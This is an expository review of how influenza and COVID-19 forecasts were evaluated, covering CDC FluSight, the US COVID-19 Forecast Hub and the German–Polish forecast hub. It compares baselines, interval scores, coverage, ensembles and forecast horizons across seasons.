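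The Columbia model's 0.55 comes from a true nowcast. The team used a separate statistical model to estimate the completed week from Google search data, then fed that estimate into its transmission models as if it were an official observation. This step improved the team's forecasts by about 7% in 2016/17. Because the transmission models forecast only the weeks that followed, Reich and colleagues left Columbia's models out of the one-week-ahead comparison between model types.

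At one week ahead, 15 of the 22 models beat the historical average in at least six of the seven seasons. At four weeks ahead, only 7 did. The drop is steep partly because the historical average doesn't use recent data, so it doesn't get worse at longer horizons, where those data are less informative.

Some regions were much easier to forecast than others. Among the models that beat the baseline on average, the mean weekly score was 0.54 in New England and 0.24 in the region around Texas. Most of that gap also appeared in the baseline, which scored 0.37 and 0.12. New England's seasons resembled each other more, and the models improved on the baseline by a roughly similar amount in both regions.

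The seasonal targets were harder to forecast. The average scores were 0.15 for the onset week, 0.23 for the peak week and 0.20 for the peak intensity, compared with 0.11, 0.17 and 0.13 for the baseline. One week before the peak, only 3 of the 22 models gave a probability of 0.3 or more to the peak falling within a week of its true date. In the peak week, 14 did.

Statistical and transmission models performed about equally well. Reich and colleagues suggest that transmission models may be at a disadvantage with ILI data, because the ILI percentage also depends on who visits a doctor, how clinics report and which other viruses are circulating.

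Data revisions lowered forecast scores more than the choice of method did. CDC revised 10% of the weekly figures across all regions by more than half a percentage point. The share was more than half in the region that includes California and less than 1% in the region around the Great Lakes. When the first published figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the scores of four leading models fell by an average of 0.29, which is most of a good forecast's score. Revisions could also change the recorded start of a season. For the region that includes New York, the data available in early 2016 put the onset in week 2 of that year. A revision around week 12 changed it to week 51 of 2015, and another in week 21 changed it to week 4 of 2016.

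### From doctor visits to hospital admissions

The pandemic made ILI a poor measure of influenza, because COVID-19 causes the same symptoms and people changed when and how they sought care. The pandemic also led the federal government to start collecting daily reports from hospitals. These included a replacement for ILI, the number of patients admitted the previous day with laboratory-confirmed influenza, which hospitals had to report from 2 February 2022.

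FluSight adopted this count as its target in 2021/22 and kept forecasting by week. To score the forecasts, evaluators shifted each daily report back by one day, to the date of admission, and added up the days of each week. FluSight had daily outcomes for more than two years, until reporting changed in 2024, but it scored only weekly totals, so its evaluations can't show whether daily forecasts would have identified a turning point sooner.

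The daily reports shortened the delay. The government published each day's admissions the next day, so a team that submitted on a Monday had almost all of the previous week's data. "One week ahead" now meant the week in progress, which ILI teams had called two weeks ahead. Revisions were also small at first. In 2021/22, 94% of updates to state counts changed them by fewer than ten admissions, and the next season 83% did. But teams that had trained on two decades of ILI data now had only a few months of comparable admissions data.

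### The first two seasons of admission forecasts

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) covers the first two rounds with the new target. Twenty-six teams took part in each round. They submitted 23 quantiles for weekly admissions one to four weeks ahead, for the nation, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. The main evaluation uses the state and territory forecasts of models that supplied at least 75% of them. It covers 18 weeks of the first season and 30 weeks of the second. The first season's evaluation starts on 21 February 2022 so that teams already had two weeks of mandatory reports.

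The baseline was now the last weekly count carried forward. Six of 23 models beat it in 2021/22 and 12 of 18 in 2022/23, counting the baseline itself and FluSight's own ensemble, which beat it in both seasons. Among the models contributed by teams, 5 of 21 beat it in the first season and 11 of 16 in the second. The improvement may be due partly to the season as well as to the models, because admissions rose and fell steeply in 2022/23 and a forecast of no change does badly in those conditions.

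The ensemble, an unweighted median, ranked second in 2021/22 with a relative WIS of 0.82 and fifth in 2022/23 with 0.77, so its rank fell even though it improved relative to the baseline. Its average WIS rose from 13.9 to 51.7 admissions and the baseline's from 17.0 to 67.7, mostly because many more people were hospitalized with influenza.

Individual models were less consistent. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, a transmission model from Northeastern University, did slightly worse than the baseline in the first season, with a relative WIS of 1.02, and was the best model in the second, at 0.61. Only Carnegie Mellon University's CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble in both seasons. Some models had a relative WIS above 12 in their worst state, while the ensemble's never exceeded 1.08. The ensemble matched or beat the baseline in about nine-tenths of the jurisdictions in 2021/22 and in all of them in 2022/23. For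 a state health department that has to choose a forecast before the season, this consistency across jurisdictions is a stronger argument for the ensemble than its average rank.

Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, and so did coverage. The table gives the coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals.

| Weeks ahead | 2021/22 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 78.8% |
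| 4 | 83.3% | 77.9% |

Errors unavoidably grow at longer horizons, but coverage need not fall if the prediction intervals widen enough. The ensemble's intervals did not widen enough, and almost all of the contributed models were also overconfident. Mathis and colleagues think the short data history may be part of the reason.

### What went wrong in periods of rapid change

The forecasts were much worse than average in some weeks. The season started early in autumn 2022, and national hospital admissions rose to 26,600 a week by early December, then fell to 3,000 by the end of January. In late November, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of jurisdictions. At four weeks ahead, coverage fell to 15% in the worst week of the season. The largest four-week-ahead errors were for the week ending 3 December, which teams had forecast in early November.

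The usual pattern is that an ensemble predicts too little while admissions are rising steeply and too much while they are falling. One cause is disagreement about timing. Suppose that three models all expect weekly admissions in a state to peak at 200 but disagree about when:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Model B | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Model C | 50 | 100 | 200 |
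| Median | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every model predicts a peak of 200, but the ensemble predicts no peak. If each model also assigns little uncertainty to the timing of its peak, the ensemble's intervals stay narrow around 100 and miss the peak no matter when it occurs.

From October 2022 to January 2023, only one model, LUcompUncertLab-humanjudgment, had a 95% coverage above 80%, and it submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation. Scoring on the log scale, which usually penalizes a missed upswing more, left the same five models at the top in both seasons. Mathis and colleagues suggest that the models may not have captured the initial rise, in which case none could gain from a score that rewards doing so.

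They also doubt that forecasts of the exact number will soon become reliable at such times. FluSight therefore added an experimental target in 2022/23, for which teams give the probability that admissions will increase or decrease. A health official could act on a high probability of a large increase even without a reliable forecast of its size. Another idea is to give more weight to models that do well in a particular phase of an epidemic, but it has been difficult to identify either the phase or the right models in advance.

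### The 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons

The 2023/24 season was more ordinary, and the ensemble did better. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, which now scored forecasts primarily on the log scale, the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 qualifying contributed models. The exception was UMass-flusion, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Nine contributed models did worse than the baseline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained more than 90% of the outcomes, but its national 50% intervals still missed the rise in November and the decline in January. Coverage across models was lowest in the week of the peak.

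Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, call the next season the worst in 15 years. It also had several peaks. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, CDC received enough forecasts from 38 models to evaluate them.

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), CDC staff and academic partners scored the ensemble in three consecutive seasons. The figures below are for states and territories. They leave out at least the first six weeks of forecasts each season, so they miss much of the steep rise in 2022.

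| Season | Ensemble WIS | Baseline WIS | Relative WIS (unrounded scores) | Ensemble 95% coverage | Baseline 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 62 | 85 | 0.73 | 81.2% | 67.8% |
| 2023/24 | 43 | 57 | 0.74 | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| 2024/25 | 75 | 125 | 0.60 | 91.4% | 77.8% |

The ensemble had both its largest errors and its largest lead over the baseline in 2024/25. The baseline predicts no change, so it is easy to beat in a volatile season, as it was in 2022/23. A lower relative WIS therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasting improved.

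The main purpose of the study was to test whether CDC should give more weight to models with a good recent record. If *r* is a model's relative WIS over the past few weeks, its weight was

w = exp(−θr) / Σ exp(−θr)

where the sum runs over all models. With θ = 0 every model counts equally, and a larger θ favours the recent leaders. At θ = 5, for example, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 1.0. Frutos and colleagues chose θ anew each week, capped any single weight at 30%, and tried weighted medians and weighted means with records of two, four and six weeks.

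In every season, at least one of these six ensembles beat the plain median, but it was rarely the same one. The weighted mean with a four-week record had a national WIS three and a half times that of the plain median in 2022/23, but two seasons later its WIS was 18% better than the median's. Weighted ensembles also need several weeks of scores before they can start, which is a disadvantage if the epidemic grows early. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the plain median may remain the better choice until one alternative consistently outperforms it.

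Model rankings in 2024/25 depended on the score. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that InfluPaint, an image-generation method adapted to epidemic curves, ranked first of 36 models on average WIS, with 97.9, but eleventh on relative WIS. The plain average depends mostly on large states and busy weeks, so InfluPaint probably did best in those states and weeks. In the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon forecasting group, the best model is PSI-PROF, with an average of 128.6. The two comparisons presumably cover different sets of forecasts, so their averages shouldn't be compared.

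Delphi changed the composition of CMU-TimeSeries three times between late November and mid-January, so the model's score for the season combines the results of several methods. Data revisions were another difficulty, and were again large in several states, including Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri. To measure their effect, Shemetov and Weber gave one of their models the final data instead of the data available at the time. That version generally beat every other model by a good margin. No team could have submitted it, but the result suggests that better nowcasts of recent weeks could improve forecasts considerably, much as Reich and colleagues had found for ILI.

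*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons from 2014/15 to 2024/25, including both targets. Statistical models generally did better than transmission and machine-learning models when the target was ILI, but there has been no consistent difference since the change to admissions. FluSight's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and this relationship was statistically significant in four of the ten seasons. Teams with poor results may be more likely to drop out, so the relationship does not necessarily mean that teams learn from taking part.

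### The 2025/26 season and the current round

According to CDC, about 30 teams contributed forecasts each week in 2025/26, including Google, which used an AI-generated model. Teams could also forecast the percentage of emergency department visits due to influenza. CDC published its full assessment, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, on 30 September 2026, but it had already noted the main problem on its weekly pages during the season.

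In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, CDC reported that forecasts had become less accurate during rapid changes in admissions that season. The ensemble's likely range for the week ending 28 February was 4,100 to 24,000 national admissions. CDC repeated this warning about accuracy in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026*, which included 41 forecasts from 32 groups.

The 2026/27 season started early. Hospitals admitted 4,811 influenza patients in the week ending 17 October, and CDC's surveillance network recorded the highest hospitalization rate for that point in the season since 2010/11, as Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Should you get a flu shot now?*. CDC reported that influenza activity was still increasing nationally in the week ending 21 November.

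Participation has also grown. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 46 forecasts from 36 groups for 11 November and repeats the caution that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes. In 32 of the 52 jurisdictions, fewer than 80% of hospitals had fully reported their data for the latest week.

The ensemble's likely range for the week ending 28 November was 8,300 to 34,400 admissions. Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a page that republishes the hospital data, gives an early count of 17,955, which is well inside the range and 75% higher than three weeks before. Admissions were therefore roughly 10,300 in the last week for which teams had data, so the range covered anything from a fall of a fifth to more than a tripling. It included the rapid rise but was too wide to help hospitals much in deciding how many beds to prepare.

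## The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub: weekly cases and deaths, daily hospital admissions

The original US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for weekly forecasts of cases and deaths but daily forecasts of hospital admissions, all by the same Monday deadline. Daily and weekly forecasts can therefore be compared within one project. But the hub never collected weekly forecasts of admissions, and it dropped daily forecasts of deaths in the summer of 2020, so any difference in accuracy between admissions and the other targets could come from the time resolution or from the outcome being forecast.

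The dataset paper by Cramer and colleagues lists the main features of each target. The table's last column gives the median weekly number of teams' main models up to May 2022.

| Target | Resolution | Places | Furthest horizon accepted | Quantiles | Models per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Weekly | Counties, states, nation | 8 weeks | 7 | 30 |
| New deaths | Weekly | States, nation | 20 weeks | 23 | 37 |
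| New hospital admissions | Daily | States, nation | 130 days | 23 | 11 |

Fewer than a third as many models forecast hospital admissions as forecast deaths, so the median admission forecast was more sensitive to individual models' errors.

### Weekly deaths

Cramer and colleagues evaluated the death forecasts of 28 models over 79 weeks, from the decline of the first wave in late April 2020 to the decline of the Delta wave in late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 locations: the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico, Guam, the US Virgin Islands and the nation as a whole.

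Eighteen of the 28 models had a relative WIS below 1, meaning their error was lower than the baseline's. The 28 include the baseline and the hub's ensemble, so 17 of the 26 models that teams contributed beat the baseline. The ensemble had the best relative WIS, 0.61, narrowly ahead of UMass-MechBayes, from the University of Massachusetts, at 0.63 and Karlen-pypm, by the physicist Dean Karlen, at 0.64. The worst model scored 3.17.

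The ensemble stood out more for its consistency. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models separately for every combination of place, week and horizon, and rescaled the ranks so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If a model has rank *r* among *n* models, then

standardized rank = 1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1)

The third best of 21 models, for example, scores 0.9. Only the ensemble scored above 0.5 for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, and it was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Yet it made the best forecast less often than any other model. A median stays near the middle of the submitted values, so one of the individual models is usually closer to the outcome, but rarely the same one from week to week.

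By contrast, JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT, two of the contributed models, were often in the top quarter and also often in the bottom quarter, because they frequently issued overconfident forecasts. The narrow intervals of such forecasts score well only when they are close to the observed value.

Extra data did not guarantee accuracy. Of the seven contributed models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less, four used data beyond the usual counts of cases, admissions and deaths, such as demographics or mobility, and three did not.

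The errors grew with the horizon, but the baseline's errors grew faster. The table gives average scores for the 50 states, in deaths per week.

| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's WIS | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model's WIS | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Best model's WIS divided by baseline's | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Number of models better than the baseline | 11 | 19 |

Across all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead, while the baseline's error nearly doubled. The baseline assumes that next week will resemble last week, which is reasonable for deaths but often fails over four weeks. Relative WIS alone might therefore make the longer forecasts look better, although their errors were larger. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their average WIS was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week, mostly because they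 underestimated how far deaths could rise.

The ensemble was least reliable when deaths were changing fast. Its worst four-week-ahead scores were for the week ending 5 December 2020, which teams had forecast in early November as the winter wave was building. Fifteen of the 26 other models scored better than the ensemble for that week. Cramer and colleagues also examined individual waves in selected states and found that forecasts were too low as a wave rose and too high as it fell, the same pattern that FluSight's ensemble shows for influenza. In North Dakota and Florida, the 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes during the wave. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

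Cramer and colleagues, however, advise caution with this kind of analysis. Evaluating forecasts only at turning points favours models that constantly predict dramatic change, because it leaves out the many weeks in which those models were wrong. Cramer and colleagues therefore use the results for individual waves to supplement the overall scores.

### Weekly cases

Case forecasts used the same weekly format and did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted from August 2020 to December 2021. About 97% were for individual counties.

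Lopez and colleagues found that only 7 of 22 models, including the hub's own ensemble, outperformed the baseline on case forecasts for states and territories (relative WIS below 1). Nationally, 11 did. They write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but they conclude in their discussion that few teams did, which fits these numbers better.

Almost all of the models were overconfident. Only LNQ-ens1 had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at the county, state and national levels, and the coverage of some models was as low as 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any of these levels.

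LNQ-ens1 was the most accurate model by most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, which its team weighted by hand each week according to recent performance. Lopez and colleagues could not determine which part of this procedure made it so accurate. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model was not tested on the Delta or Omicron waves, which were among the hardest periods for the other models. The pairwise comparison adjusts for missing weeks, but it cannot show how well a model would have forecast the periods it missed.

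To find out when the forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues divided each state's epidemic into four phases: increasing, peak, decreasing and nadir, the low point between waves. They based the phases on the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. Cases grow when it is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. They then fitted a regression model to the logarithm of the WIS for each team, adjusting for the horizon and the number of cases.

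Most models did worst while cases were increasing, next worst while they were decreasing, and better around peaks and nadirs. Coverage was highest in the nadir phase. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50%. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage below that level.

The baseline forecast a flat trend, yet it beat most teams even while cases were rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider prediction intervals, since many teams predicted the trend better but made their intervals too narrow. Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble beat the baseline in all four phases.

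Lopez and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts had the right direction. They counted a forecast as increasing if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest observed count, meaning that the team gave at least a 75% chance of a rise. Such forecasts were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, followed by weeks of growth, so teams often became confident of a rise when it was about to end. Most forecasts were stable or uncertain.

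The models also did worse, relative to the baseline, in small places than in large ones. Lopez and colleagues think chance plays a larger role in small populations. Weekly totals reduce random noise, but not enough in a county with a handful of cases a week. The hub's ensemble was an exception, with a similar relative WIS at every geographic level.

Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without weeks whose counts health departments later revised, and again without weeks in which reported counts were far outside the expected range. Their main findings barely changed, so faulty data does not appear to explain them.

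### Daily hospital admissions

In *On the predictability of COVID-19* (2021), Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included leaders of the hub, attribute the daily format to an early formatting decision. They do not argue that hospitals needed daily forecasts, or that daily forecasts of admissions were more accurate than weekly ones would have been.

The timing supports this explanation. The hub stored hospital forecasts from the spring of 2020, but it had no standard series to score them against until November, when it began directing teams to the federal counts on HealthData.gov. It built its first admissions ensemble in the week of 7 December. The hub adopted the daily format before it began using the federal daily data, so those data cannot have been the original reason for the format.

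A daily hospital admissions forecast submitted on a Monday started on Tuesday and, in the hub's four-week ensemble, ran for up to 28 days. Its first seven days therefore ended the following Monday, two days after the end of the week that the hub called "one week ahead" for cases and deaths.

For the first seven months, the hub also screened the admission forecasts for plausibility. In the version that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used from February 2021, a model's forecast for a state entered the ensemble only if

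|mean of the first 7 predicted medians − mean of the last 7 reported counts| ≤ 4 × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the state's daily counts over the last 14 days. If a state had averaged 50 admissions a day with a standard deviation of 8, the average forecast for the coming week had to lie between 18 and 82. Both means cover seven days, so a regular weekly cycle cancels out of the comparison. It does not cancel out of *s*, and a state with a strong weekly cycle therefore had a more lenient test. The hub stopped using the check in July 2021.

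The weekly cycle was harder to deal with in the scores. Reich and colleagues calculated the WIS for each day's forecast, added up the scores by week, and divided the ensemble's result by the baseline's:

relative WIS for a week = Σ daily WIS of the ensemble / Σ daily WIS of the baseline

Summing the scores in this way makes the results easier to plot, but it isn't the same as scoring a forecast of the weekly total. The baseline still carries a single day's count forward to every later day. If that count was unusually high or low, the same error affects all seven daily scores, and summing them does not remove it.

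A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A state admits 108 patients each weekday, 90 on Saturday and 70 on Sunday, for a total of 700 every week. An ensemble predicts 100 admissions every day, which is the correct average but with no weekly cycle. If the ensemble and the baseline each give only a median, the WIS equals the absolute error, and the ensemble's errors add up to 80 over a week. The baseline's errors depend on which day of the week was observed last.

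| Last observed day | Baseline's forecast for each day | Baseline's total error | Ensemble's total error | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 108 | 56 | 80 | 1.43 |
| Sunday | 70 | 210 | 80 | 0.38 |

The ensemble looks much worse than the baseline in one case and much better in the other, although neither the epidemic nor the ensemble's forecast has changed. With weekly totals, both forecasts would be 700, which is exactly right.

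The real baseline had wide intervals, which reduced this effect. It also probably started from the same weekday most of the time, because the hub had a fixed weekly timetable. But even a constant bias distorts the comparison, because a baseline that starts too low does worse than it should when admissions are rising and may do better than it should when they are falling. Random variation in the last day's count adds to the distortion.

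Reich and colleagues warn that the baseline's performance varied more for admissions than for the other targets. They also found the plots of relative WIS hardest to interpret for admissions, because day-of-week effects added noise to the ensemble's scores as well. This suggests that admissions had a weekly reporting cycle like the one other researchers had measured in cases and deaths, though Reich and colleagues do not give its size.

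*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) scores the daily admission forecasts from before and during the first Omicron wave by how useful they would be to a hypothetical official dividing a limited supply of medical resources among the states. For a shortage that lasts only a few days, a forecast for a particular day contains information that a weekly total lacks.

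### The shortened horizons

By the summer of 2021, the hub's leaders had noticed that the ensemble was sometimes very inaccurate when forecasts would have been most useful. On 6 September, they shortened the horizon of its case forecasts from four weeks to two. From 27 September, the official ensemble forecast cases only one week ahead and admissions only 14 days ahead, down from 28. It still forecast deaths up to four weeks ahead.

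Reich and colleagues based the decision on two measures, coverage and relative WIS. One week ahead, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for all three targets, which was slightly too few but acceptable. At four weeks, coverage was still 88% for deaths. For cases, it was below 80% at both three and four weeks, and coverage for admissions fell between the two. Only forecasts of admissions one to four days ahead, from December 2020 onward, had more than 95% coverage.

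These averages hide sustained periods when coverage was below 50%. Reich and colleagues found such periods for cases and admissions, but not for deaths, when they calculated coverage separately for each week. Low coverage for several weeks in a row, in more than one wave, suggests that the model's intervals are systematically too narrow. A single week of low coverage is weak evidence of this, because errors in different states tend to coincide.

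This led to an informal rule that the hub would consider a forecast too unreliable to publish if its 95% intervals had ever contained less than half of the outcomes for more than three consecutive weeks. Nearly all the horizons that the hub suspended had failed this test.

Reich and colleagues state that they chose the rule after looking at the plots, so it describes what they considered unacceptable and is not an independent test of the forecasts. The rule is also lenient, since an ensemble could miss more than half of the outcomes for three weeks and still pass. Because very wide intervals would always satisfy the rule, they also required some evidence from relative WIS that the ensemble was better than the baseline.

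The targets differed most clearly in relative WIS. For deaths, the ensemble's relative WIS improved from 0.67 at one week to 0.53 at four weeks, consistent with the pattern Cramer and colleagues found. For cases and admissions, the ensemble's advantage over the baseline shrank as the horizon grew. The ensemble was still better than the baseline on average at every horizon, but it was worse in many individual weeks, especially during the Delta wave.

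The gap between the new limits was larger than the difference between their labels. The table gives the last day covered by an ensemble dated Monday 27 September 2021.

| Target | Furthest published horizon | Last day covered | Days after the Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1 week ahead | Saturday 2 October | 5 |
| Admissions | 14 days ahead | Monday 11 October | 14 |
| Deaths | 4 weeks ahead | Saturday 23 October | 26 |

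Admission forecasts kept a horizon almost three times as long as case forecasts did, perhaps partly because the coverage rule is easier to satisfy with daily counts. If a team expects two admissions a day in a small state, or 14 a week, with Poisson noise, its 95% interval is 0 to 5 for a day and 7 to 22 for a week. If the true rate is three a day, the daily interval still contains 92% of outcomes, but the weekly interval contains only 64%. The noise in daily counts hides the error. This hardly matters in large states, where even a daily count is precise enough to reveal a 50% error. Reich and colleagues applied the same 50% coverage threshold to daily and weekly intervals, so the admission forecasts may have had an easier test in the smaller states. They did check the 14-day limit against the results for each daily horizon, and those supported it too.

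The hub kept collecting the longer forecasts but moved them to a separate research ensemble, which it did not intend for public health decisions. Before restoring them, Reich and colleagues required evidence that included both the rise and the fall of another wave, since long-range forecasts can look accurate for months before they fail. The hub still had the 14-day limit for admissions when it closed.

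CDC decided separately which forecasts to show the public, using criteria that changed over time, and it sometimes published case forecasts for up to four weeks ahead. It stopped publishing case forecasts on 22 December 2021. The last set, posted at the start of the Omicron wave, had the highest WIS that Lopez and colleagues recorded. In most places, the number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

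### Why cases were harder to forecast than deaths

COVID-19 deaths usually occur weeks after a positive test, so a team forecasting deaths can look at recent cases, which include many of the people who will die in the coming weeks. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, and all but four used case data as an input. Two of the four were simple reference models, and another was the ensemble, which used case data indirectly through its members.

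Case forecasters had no comparable warning signal. Many of the people who will test positive in four weeks have not yet caught the virus, so a case forecast depends on transmission in the meantime, which is affected by new variants, public policy and how people respond to the news. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

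Researchers have looked for earlier signals with limited success. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts modestly, and studies of wastewater had mixed results. Reich and colleagues add that the gains from digital data were largest when cases were stable and often disappeared when forecasters needed them most, as cases began to rise quickly.

Case counts were also less stable because they depended on how many people took a test and how quickly laboratories reported the results. Home tests later changed which infections reached the official count. Teams had to forecast cases by report date, which could be some time after infection. Lopez and colleagues suggest that data by date of infection, symptoms or testing would let nowcasting models detect changes sooner.

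The two main evaluations are not exactly comparable, because the one for cases includes the start of the Omicron wave and the one for deaths ended before it. But Reich and colleagues compared all the targets before Omicron and found the same order, with forecasts of deaths the most reliable, then admissions, then cases. The events usually happen in the reverse order, so admission forecasters had some advance warning from cases, but less than death forecasters had. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in France also did well, and that the models used for them generally included local case reports.

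The timing of each outcome can therefore explain the ranking without reference to daily or weekly resolution. Weekly targets ranked both first and last, so a weekly format did not guarantee reliable forecasts. The daily format may still have made admission forecasts look better or worse than a weekly format would have, but the hub's results include no weekly admission forecasts for the same weeks to test this.

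Deaths were the easiest outcome to forecast, but they give officials the least useful early warning, because they rise weeks after the infections that cause them. Lopez and colleagues recommend using case forecasts only together with other indicators, such as hospital data and estimates of the current reproduction number.

### Closure and the weekly successor

According to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub archive, the hub stopped accepting case forecasts in the week of 20 February 2023 and death forecasts in the week of 6 March. Daily hospital admissions were then its only target. CDC (2023) charts from 25 December of that year still plot admissions by day, with an ensemble and eight individual models. The vertical axis for the US Virgin Islands goes no higher than two admissions a day, so a daily forecast there was little more than a choice between zero, one and two.

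The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped evaluating forecasts regularly before it stopped collecting them. Its last report on the accuracy of hospital forecasts is dated 23 June 2023, although a public dashboard updated the scores until March 2024. The hub closed to new submissions on 1 May 2024, one day after hospitals were released from the requirement to report COVID-19 data. It did not give this as its reason, but without mandatory reporting it would have had less complete data for scoring daily forecasts.

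CDC's current COVID-19 hub collects forecasts of weekly rather than daily hospital admissions. A baseline that carries the last count forward now starts from a seven-day total, so its score no longer depends on the weekday of the last count. Relative WIS values from the new hub are therefore not comparable with those for the old daily forecasts.

CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gives an ensemble median of about 3,600 national hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October 2026, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 admissions for the week ending 10 October, so the interval ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a half within two weeks. The ensemble also forecast that COVID-19 would account for 0.4% of emergency department visits in the week ending 24 October, with an interval of 0.25% to 0.66%. The share two weeks earlier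 was 0.44%.

Determining whether the intervals are well calibrated takes a season or more of outcomes. Researchers have compared the hub's ensemble with AI-generated models over the 2024/25 season, but they disagree about what the comparison shows.

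## European forecast hubs

European hubs apply the same weekly target to countries that test, count and publish in different ways. An early hub covered only Germany and Poland, and its organisers set the evaluation rules before they had any results.

### Germany and Poland in autumn 2020

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, evaluated forecasts of weekly cases and deaths from 12 October to 19 December 2020. Four days before the first forecasts, they deposited a protocol that named the WIS as the main score, an unweighted median as the main ensemble, and the last weekly count carried forward as a baseline. Under this protocol, a model that missed a week got the worst score that any other model received for that target, so no team could gain by skipping weeks that looked hard to predict.

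Thirteen teams contributed 14 models, most of which simulated transmission or extrapolated recent growth rates. Two were agent-based models, which simulate individual people and their contacts. Another, EpiExpert, averaged predictions that experts and lay people entered in a web app. The models' forecasts often conflicted. On 19 October, their forecasts of German cases ranged from a return to the low counts of previous weeks to exponential growth.

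The follow-up study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), covers 12 weekly rounds of forecasts from 11 January to 29 March 2021. The table shows the median ensemble's average WIS divided by the baseline's in each of the two periods.

| Target | Autumn 2020, 1 week ahead | Autumn 2020, 2 weeks ahead | Early 2021, 1 week ahead | Early 2021, 2 weeks ahead |
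|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Polish cases | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| German deaths | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Polish deaths | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Each ratio comes from only 9 to 12 forecasts, so small differences mean little. But the ensemble's advantage for cases shrank in the second week in both countries and both periods, while its advantage for deaths held or grew.

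For German cases in autumn 2020, the models' advantage over the baseline had almost disappeared at two weeks. The baseline always predicts a plateau, and German cases were on a plateau for roughly half of the study. Many models correctly picked up the October rise but then extended it into November, when a partial lockdown and new testing rules flattened the curve. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, warned that the count for 9 to 15 November was not fully comparable with earlier weeks.

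EpiExpert adapted faster than most, perhaps because its participants knew about the new restrictions before any effect appeared in the data. However, two models that did not account for restrictions also adapted quickly, so this explanation is uncertain.

The ensemble performed well but was not clearly the best. FIAS_FZJ-Epi1Ger, a transmission model, had a lower weighted interval score (WIS) than the ensemble for German cases at both horizons (5,709 against 8,094 one week ahead). Most models were overconfident. The ensemble's 95% intervals had above-average coverage, but it was still below 95%.

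Deaths were also sometimes hard to forecast. In the week ending 19 December, most models considerably underestimated the rise in German deaths. Total cases had been flat until early December, but cases among the oldest people had kept rising. Most models used only the total for all ages, so their forecasts could not account for this.

### Why the organisers focused on two weeks

Teams also submitted forecasts three and four weeks ahead, but Bracher and colleagues considered these of limited use for cases. The four-week horizon came from the US hub, which had chosen it for deaths because deaths lag infections by long enough that new policies hardly affect them within four weeks. The German and Polish hub extended the same horizons to cases in the summer of 2020, when case numbers were low and restrictions rarely changed.

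In autumn, governments changed restrictions every few weeks, so case numbers more than two weeks ahead depended on decisions not yet made. Most of the models assumed that current policy would continue. Bracher and colleagues therefore describe the longer forecasts as projections for a scenario with constant restrictions. The hub continued to collect them, but its public dashboard showed only the first two weeks by default. The second week ended only 12 days after the Monday on which the forecast was dated.

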